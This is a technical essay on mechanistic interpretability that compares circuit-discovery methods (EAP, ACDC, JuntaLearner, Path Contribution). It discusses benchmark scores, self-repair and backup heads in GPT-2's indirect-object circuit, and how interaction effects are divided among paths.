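In the first results on MIB, the benchmark from Mueller and colleagues, gradient methods and methods that train an on/off switch for each edge did best at finding circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the scores from a public competition that used the benchmark.

Both scoring rules start from the circuit's faithfulness,

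f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)),

where m is the logit difference, N is the full network, C is the circuit with everything else on x_c, and ∅ is the network with every edge on x_c. With x_c as the reference value, f is the effect along the circuit's paths divided by the total effect. The ACDC circuit from the two-layer network has f = (22 − 42)/(12 − 42) = 0.67. Contestants submitted circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the components. One rule measures the average distance of f from 1, so lower is better. The other rewards high values of f without limit.

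On the distance rule, random selections of edges score about 0.7. For GPT-2 small on the two-name sentences, EAP and EAP-IG scored 0.03 and the best entries reached 0.02, so this task barely distinguishes good methods. Harder tasks distinguish them better. For Llama 3.1 8B on the harder of two sets of school science questions, EAP scored 0.18 and EAP-IG 0.22.

Under the other rule, a circuit that matched the model exactly would score 1, but the best entry for GPT-2 small scored 2.43. A circuit can score above 1 by leaving out components that work against the right answer. It then performs the task better than the model, which is useful for some purposes but makes it a bad description of the model.

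Arad and colleagues found that no method was clearly best, and they did not compare running times. Averaging the scores of several methods helped, as did discarding edges whose effect changes sign from one sample of prompts to another. One entry, Isolating Path Effects, scored whole paths from input to output rather than individual edges, which brings it closest to Pearl's definition. It matched the best distance score for GPT-2 small, at 0.02, but scored 0.57 for Qwen-2.5, not much better than chance.

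### Does a circuit belong to the task?

A circuit for a task should stay roughly the same when the prompts change in ways that don't matter, and it should differ from the circuits for unrelated tasks. The evidence that circuits stay the same is mostly discouraging. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing the examples of a concept with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* finds that rephrasing prompts has the same effect across many tasks. It offers a gradient method that makes circuits depend less on which prompts are sampled, but no such fix for rephrasing. Since nobody can try every phrasing, it concludes that finding one circuit for a whole task may be impossible.

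Some of this instability comes from the search. Méloux and colleagues note that any method must score edges on single inputs, combine the scores, and then decide which edges to include in the circuit. The last two steps can turn a small fluctuation into a different circuit, just as moving τ from 8 to 5 added a path in the two-layer network. They suggest that a measure giving more weight to important edges might reveal a stable core. Bayat Makou and colleagues found such a core in their copying task. They also cite work in which the model Gemma 2B's circuit for subject–verb agreement was much the same in English and Spanish.

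Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov ran each circuit on the other tasks. Most circuits preserved almost none of the model's performance on unrelated tasks, while the variants of greater-than largely shared a mechanism. The proportion of components two circuits shared was a poor predictor of how well one would perform the other's task. The circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems") and the circuit for naming a capital's country overlapped by 58 per cent. The category circuit achieved a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit achieved only 0.2 on categories. This difference may be due entirely to the category circuit's much larger size.

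### Sufficient but not complete

Different searches may also return different circuits because several circuits are equally good. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a network that decides by majority vote. Suppose, for illustration, that five components each vote for answer A on x_r and answer B on x_c, and the output is the answer with more votes. If three components keep x_r and the other two receive x_c, the output is still A. The hypothesis that only those three matter therefore has an average unexplained effect of zero, even though all five play the same role. The same is true of any three of the five, so ten different three-component hypotheses score perfectly.

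The three components are sufficient to produce the answer, but the set is not complete, because it leaves out others that contribute. Exchanging the inputs doesn't reveal the omission. If the chosen three receive x_c and the other two keep x_r, B wins by three votes to two, so the three also look necessary. The greater-than circuit passed both tests, but they can't rule out that it omits such components too.

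Damaging the circuit and the full network in the same way does expose the omission. If one of the chosen three receives x_c, the full network still has four votes for A and its answer stays the same. In the circuit, the two outsiders already vote for B, so only two votes for A remain and the answer changes. Wang and colleagues used this principle to test their circuit, comparing it with the whole model after removing the same components from both.

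Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov expect a circuit that is both faithful and complete to be nearly unique, but they did not run this test on their own circuits. The test takes a lot of computation, and it isn't clear which components to damage. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and a component missing from the circuit may matter only when a particular few of the others are damaged together.

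## Interactions: when the effects of separate paths do not add up

In the two-layer network, changing the input from 1 to 2 along one path at a time gives effects that add up to 26, but changing it along all four paths together raises the output by 30. The remaining 4 comes from the interaction between the paths of x3 and x2, which meet inside a square.

In its four-input form, the output is (2x3 + x2)² + 2x1 + x0. The square expands to 4x3² + 4x3x2 + x2², whose middle term depends on both x3 and x2. That term is 4 when both inputs are 1. Raising either input alone to 2 makes it 8, a rise of 4, so the two separate rises add up to 8. Raising both to 2 makes it 16, a rise of 12. The extra 4 can't be assigned to either path alone. The whole effect was of this kind for the aspirin patient, who recovers only with both the drug and aspirin.

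An error of 4 in 30 would rarely matter, but in language models interaction can make the most important head of a circuit rank very low, and can make removing some attention heads more damaging than removing all of them.

### A component and the routes around it

When a researcher patches a component M, the residual stream still carries information around M, and later layers receive the sum of the two. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show how this affects the result. Taking the counterfactual input x_c as the reference value, they compare two effects of moving to the original input x_r: the natural indirect effect, which denoising M measures, and the total indirect effect, which noising M measures. (Their own names for the two are "pure" and "natural" indirect effect.) The total indirect effect equals the natural indirect effect plus an interaction term:

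interaction = Y(x_r) − Y(x_r, M(x_c)) − Y(x_c, M(x_r)) + Y(x_c).

The interaction is by definition the total indirect effect minus the natural indirect effect, because the subtraction leaves these four outputs. For f0 in the two-layer network, with x_r = 1 and x_c = 2, the outputs are 12, 30, 20 and 42, so the interaction is 12 − 30 − 20 + 42 = 4. The total indirect effect is −18 and the natural indirect effect is −22, which also gives a difference of 4. This is the same 4 as before, because patching f0 changes x3 while x2 bypasses f0.

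What determines the size of the interaction is a more interesting question. Let δ_M be the change in M's output between the two inputs, δ_B the change in everything that bypasses M, and Ψ the function that turns the stream after M into the final output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B,

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs. Second derivatives measure curvature, or how far a function departs from a straight line. In the two-layer network, f0 changes by −2 and the bypass by −1. The later function is A² + A, whose second derivative is 2, and (−2) × 2 × (−1) = 4.

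The interaction is therefore at most the product of the two changes' lengths and the greatest curvature in that region. It is zero if either the component or its bypass does not respond to the change of input, or if later layers respond to the two changes additively, as they do wherever they are linear.

This may explain why Vig and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total. They had changed only "she" to "he", which keeps both changes small. The explanation is incomplete, because on a gender-bias task from the same study, the rankings of heads by the two indirect effects had a correlation of only 0.603. Across all the tasks and models that Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested, this correlation ranged from 0.996, for subject–verb agreement, to 0.10, for the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL.

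Interaction is also rare in some of the networks that researchers use to test their methods. The program Tracr turns code into transformer weights, so researchers know the correct circuits in advance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component or pair of inputs in 99 of 129 such networks. Tracr stores each variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so a component's output and the signal that bypasses it seldom enter the same operation. These networks therefore barely test whether a search method can handle the interactions in trained networks.

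### The circuit for indirect objects

The best evidence about interaction in a trained model comes from the circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. In their task, the one about Mary and John at the store, the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object of the sentence. The model preferred the right name in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 examples, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

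Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the logits. The largest direct contributions came from three name mover heads, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which attend to a name and copy it to the output. Two negative name movers instead lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues then patched the paths into the name movers' queries and found four S-inhibition heads (S for subject), which reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name, "John".

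The S-inhibition heads in turn depend on heads that detect the repetition. Three duplicate-token heads detect it directly, and four induction heads detect it using the output of two previous-token heads. In total, the circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, including eight backup heads that I cover in the discussion of self-repair.

The circuit alone achieved 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference. Wang and colleagues also used it to predict that, if the model works by excluding the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" made the model rank the wrong name higher 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.4 per cent for an extra mention of the subject. They concede that someone could have thought of this example without the circuit.

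Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head's effects on 1,000 prompt pairs, with three unrelated names in the counterfactual prompt. The table shows nine of the circuit's heads. Rank 1 is the most helpful of the 144 heads.

| Head | Role | Natural indirect effect (rank) | Interaction | Total indirect effect (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | +2.575 (1) | −2.281 | +0.294 (12) |
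| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.0 | Name mover | +0.821 (3) | −0.443 | +0.378 (10) |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | +0.481 (4) | −0.368 | +0.113 (20) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | +1.236 | +1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.020 (19) | +1.062 | +1.082 (2) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | +0.544 | +0.544 (5) |
| 4.11 | Previous token | +0.001 (62) | +0.451 | +0.451 (7) |
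| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | +0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Each measure misses a different group of heads. A researcher who ranks heads by total indirect effect, the usual practice, would undervalue the name movers and even conclude that head 9.6 is among the most harmful in the model. Four backup heads that behave like name movers also drop, from between 4th and 12th place to between 15th and 128th.

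Ranking by natural indirect effect instead misses most of the heads that detect repetition. All nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads are in the top 26 by total indirect effect, but only head 5.5 is in the top 26 by natural indirect effect. These heads influence where later heads attend. The counterfactual prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so directing the name movers to a different position in it does little to favour one name over the other. The repetition-detecting heads' contribution therefore appears only when the rest of the prompt is intact.

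Swapping the two names instead brings the two rankings close together, but all four induction heads, not only head 5.5, then fall outside the top 26, so this does not solve the problem.

### Groups of components

A study usually ranks single components and then removes or keeps a whole set of them. Let D(C) be the fall in the output when a run on x_r patches every component in a set C with its value on x_c. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that D(C) is the sum of the members' total indirect effects plus a cross-interaction for every subset of two or more members. For a pair, the cross-interaction is

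D(A and B) − D(A) − D(B).

The interaction term for a subset of two or more heads is the part of their joint effect that remains after subtracting the contributions of all smaller subsets. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million of these terms, and scores for single heads include none of them.

For example, in the greater-than circuit, patching MLP 1 alone lowers the logit difference by 0.374 and patching MLP 2 alone lowers it by 0.517. Patching both lowers it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. This suggests that each MLP partly compensates when the other is patched.

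Components that work in series usually show the opposite pattern, with a joint effect smaller than the sum of their separate effects. In the two-layer network, patching f0 raises the output by 18 and patching f1 raises it by 27, but patching both raises it by only 29. The stored value of f1 already includes the influence of f0, so patching f0 as well adds only the effect f0 has through paths that bypass f1. In the indirect-object circuit, all 36 pairings of an S-inhibition head with a repetition-detecting head show this pattern.

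The most striking cross-interaction is between the 26 circuit heads and the other 118 heads. Patching the circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and patching the others lowered it by 1.44, but patching all 144 together lowered it by only 3.68. The cross-interaction is therefore about 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or −2.5. Patching the circuit heads alone lowered the logit difference more than patching all the heads on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few odd sentences cannot explain the result.

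With the circuit intact, the other 118 heads raise the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit is removed, they lower it by about 1.1, favouring the wrong name, so removing them as well partly restores it. The contribution of these heads therefore has no single value, and even its sign depends on whether the circuit is intact.

Wang and colleagues met the same difficulty when they compared their circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. Their logit differences stayed close when the heads removed were random subsets or a whole class. But a search that removed heads one by one to maximise the gap found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. Most of these sets mixed heads from several classes, which made them hard to predict from the heads' roles.

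### Backups and self-repair

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. They repeated their path patching on the damaged model, selected the eight heads that now had the largest direct effect on the logits, and called them backup name movers. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. McGrath and colleagues later found this kind of compensation, known as self-repair, in language models trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

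Philosophers have a standard example of a cause that is hidden in this way. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have broken it if she had not thrown. Her throw caused the bottle to break, even though it made no difference to whether the bottle broke. Philosophers call this preemption.

A path-specific effect captures Suzy's role in breaking the bottle. Her throw affects the bottle by a direct route, in which her rock hits it, and an indirect route, in which her rock stops Billy's from hitting it. If the reference value is that she throws, and we change this to not throwing along the direct route only, Billy's rock still misses and the bottle survives. The total effect is zero because the indirect route cancels the direct one.

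*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) treats backup heads and the self-repair of layers as cases of preemption, and argues that tests that change one component at a time systematically miss redundant causes. Redundancy is common in trained networks. Researchers can often prune a large model, or train a smaller one to imitate it, with little loss of performance.

The name "backup" fits some of the eight heads better than others. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured each head's total indirect effect before and after patching the name movers. Head 10.2 behaves like a backup, with its effect growing from 0.05 to 0.31, and 11.2 switches from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (+0.24). But the effect stays about the same for 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, three of the four heads that most resemble name movers. This is consistent with the original experiment, which selected heads for a large direct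 effect after the removal, whether or not that effect had grown.

Part of the apparent repair comes from components that already worked against the name movers. Negative name mover 10.7 lowers the logit difference by 1.25 in the intact model, but raises it by 0.27 once the name movers are removed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) generalises this observation and describes the opposition as a constant feature of the intact model. On this account, no head needs to switch on when others are removed. The paper also cites work by Rushing and Nanda that traces self-repair partly to layer normalisation. Removing a component's output can shrink the residual stream, and normalisation then scales up the rest.

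An explanation of how the intact model behaves can reasonably leave out a true backup, which is inactive until something fails, but not a counterweight, which is active on every prompt.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) searches directly for backup components, but the user must already know which components are primary. Given a set of primary components, the method finds the components that compensate when this set fails and tests whether they are responsible for the repair.

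### Reading the interaction as information

Vaidyanathan and colleagues use interaction to sort heads and do not recommend trying to remove it from the measurements. A large natural indirect effect with a negative interaction suggests that a head's function overlaps with that of other heads. A natural indirect effect near zero with a positive interaction suggests that a head matters only in the right context. A negative natural indirect effect with a positive interaction marks a harmful head whose effect the rest of the model partly counteracts.

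For single heads, this takes only one noising run and one denoising run per head for each pair of prompts. In GPT-2 small, examining every pair of heads would take another 10,296 runs per prompt pair, and doing the same for larger groups soon becomes impossible.

The sign of the interaction is also an imperfect guide. Three heads with a negative interaction do not respond when the name movers disappear. The induction heads and the negative name movers both have positive interactions, but their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. Averages can also mislead, because the standard deviation of the natural indirect effect across prompts exceeds the size of its mean for 22 of the 26 circuit heads. GPT-2's circuit divides neatly into groups that earlier researchers had already labelled. A researcher would have much less to check her interpretation against in a model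 without such groups.

### Scoring sets while pinning others

Another response is to patch many different sets of components and find out which members make a set effective. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, combine this with an idea from the rock-throwing example. They split a network's components into three groups. They patch the components in a set M, pin some later components W to their original values, and let the rest respond freely. The pinned components, which they call witnesses, play the part of Billy's rock, which still misses. The score of a set is

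Y(x_r) − Y(x_r, M(x_c), W(x_r)),

and the witness-integrated set effect (WISE) is the average of such scores over many choices of M and W. In Pearl's terms, pinning W excludes the paths from M that pass through W.

On the indirect-object task, the group of backup heads has a larger effect (0.74) than the name movers (0.14) when nothing is pinned. With witnesses, the name movers have the larger effect (1.16, compared with 0.60 for the backup heads).

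Trying every set is impossible with 144 heads, so the paper introduces a search program, JuntaLearner. Each head has an adjustable score. At each step, the program adds random Gumbel noise to the scores, patches the k heads with the highest noisy scores, and uses gradients to raise the scores of heads that made the patch effective. It starts with large sets, which can reveal effects that need several heads, and moves to smaller ones to distinguish between individual heads. For GPT-2 small, the set sizes are 20, 10, 6, 3 and 1.

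*Slaying the Hydra* compares circuits on five tasks in each of three models, with up to 8 billion parameters. It measures faithfulness and two new criteria, "kill" and "net". "Kill" is how much of the behaviour disappears when the circuit itself receives x_c, as a share of what disappears when all heads receive it. "Net" subtracts the average damage that removing the circuit does to other tasks. The figures below are averages over circuit sizes, weighted towards small circuits. All the methods rank heads by signed effects except JuntaLearner and Matryoshka Attribution, a recent method that trains a ranking for faithfulness.

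| Method | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, tuned for each task | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Exact patching of single heads | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| EAP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

With one setting per model, JuntaLearner barely outperforms patching heads one at a time, even though it was motivated by that method's inability to detect interactions. The tuned version does better, but it benefits from using the best of 24 to 76 settings for each task, and the other methods were not tuned this way.

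These results also provide little support for using witnesses. The standard settings for all three models pin nothing, and pinning every eligible head lowered all three scores on GPT-2 and Llama. On Qwen3, it improved the net score but lowered the other two. Using sets helped more consistently, since starting with large sets and shrinking them beat training on single heads on every model and criterion.

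On the MIB benchmark, a single untuned run beat Matryoshka Attribution's published circuits on kill and net. Its faithfulness curves were also much closer to the full model's, at an average distance of about 0.24, compared with 0.92 for Matryoshka Attribution. Matryoshka Attribution recovered the behaviour with smaller circuits, but then overshot the full model's performance. The two programs have different objectives, since one trains by patching the circuit and the other by patching everything outside it. If backups exist, the heads that can sustain a behaviour may not be the ones whose removal destroys it.

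JuntaLearner's running time depends on the number of training steps, not the number of heads, which helps with large models. On Llama 3.1 8B, it took 14 to 16 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 minutes for exact patching. On the two smaller models, it was two to eight times slower than exact patching. The main experiments cover only attention heads, so they don't show how well the method handles a circuit that relies on MLPs.

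### Dividing the interaction among the paths

None of these methods determines how much of the 30 in the two-layer network belongs to each path. Statisticians have studied the same question in populations. In *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, Daniel, De Stavola and colleagues (2015) divide the effect of heavy drinking on blood pressure among four paths: through body mass index, through a liver enzyme, through both in turn, and through neither. The effect along each path depends on whether the other three carry the value for drinking or for not drinking, so each effect has eight versions. There are 8⁴ = 4,096 ways to pick one version per path, and only 24 of them add up to the total effect.

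Four paths can be switched from the old value to the new in 24 different orders, and each order gives a decomposition of the total effect. The two-layer network has the same pattern of paths, with f0 and f1 as the mediators, but its 24 orders give only two different decompositions, depending on whether x3 or x2 changes first.

| Way of measuring | x3 | x2 | x1 | x0 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
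| x3 changes before x2 (12 orders) | 16 | 11 | 2 | 1 | 30 |
| x2 changes before x3 (12 orders) | 20 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 30 |
| Average over all 24 orders | 18 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 30 |
| Each path changed alone | 16 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 26 |

Both divisions in the first two rows are correct, and nothing in the network is a reason to prefer one over the other. Daniel and colleagues call the corresponding choice for a single mediator "somewhat arbitrary", because it only determines whether the interaction counts as direct or indirect. With n mediators in sequence there are (2ⁿ)! possible decompositions, or 40,320 for three mediators.

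The third row is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a group's earnings among its members. The paths' Shapley values always add up to the total effect, and the method treats all orders alike. It also splits an interaction between two paths equally, so x3 and x2 each get 2 of the missing 4. But no experiment on the network gives an effect of 18 for x3. Changing that path adds 16 or 20, depending on what x2 carries, and 18 is the average. A researcher who wants to predict the effect of removing the path needs one of the two original figures.

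Computing a path's Shapley value exactly requires measuring its effect under every combination of the other paths, and with k paths there are 2^(k−1) such combinations. Thirty paths give more than 500 million combinations, and even a coarse graph of GPT-2 small has nearly 17 million paths.

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, propose a measure of each path's contribution that takes less computation and also adds up across paths. They move the input gradually from a baseline to its final value. At each small step, they multiply the rates of change along a path's edges, and they sum these products over all the steps. By the chain rule, the products for all the paths sum to the output's overall rate of change, so the contributions sum to the total change in the output.

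For the path of x3, a small increase in x changes f0 at a rate of 2, and f1 then responds at a rate of 2A. Since A = 3x in an ordinary run, the product is 12x. Its average between x = 1 and x = 2 is 18, so the Path Contribution is 18, the same as the Shapley value. If f1 cubed its input instead of squaring it, the two measures would differ, and the path of x3 would have a Shapley value of 125 and a Path Contribution of 126.

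Liu and colleagues illustrate the advantage with the function a + b − ab. When a and b are both 1, the output is 1, and either input alone would be enough to produce it, just as either rock alone could have broken the bottle. Removing each of the function's four paths in turn gives effects that sum to 0, while adding each path to an otherwise empty network gives effects that sum to 2. The Path Contributions sum to the output, 1, with half from a and half from b. This division is sensible when the two causes are interchangeable, but it would not show that Suzy's rock reached the bottle first.

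The method can also find paths that cancel. In a small network that recognises handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues examined a neuron that is active on images of a 3 but barely affects the score for "3". Its 16,384 onward paths carried large positive and negative contributions that almost cancelled, and measuring the whole neuron would not have revealed them. They also patched each of the neuron's 100 strongest paths in about 3,000 contexts. The effects varied between contexts, and the Path Contribution usually summarised them well.

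To avoid listing every path, their search program keeps an upper limit on how much any continuation of a partial path could contribute, and extends the most promising partial path first. It found the 100,000 strongest of about 10²⁸ paths in a 12-layer network in 11 minutes on a laptop. The search is not guaranteed to be this fast in general, and memory is a serious obstacle for transformers. In GPT-2 small, a table of the rates of change between individual neurons in one pair of layers would take 2.5 terabytes.

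Liu and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina, but not on language models. When the input changes gradually from a black screen to a picture, the halfway point is a darker version of the picture. The gradual change would be harder to interpret in a language model, because the vector halfway between the embeddings of "Mary" and "John" does not stand for any word.
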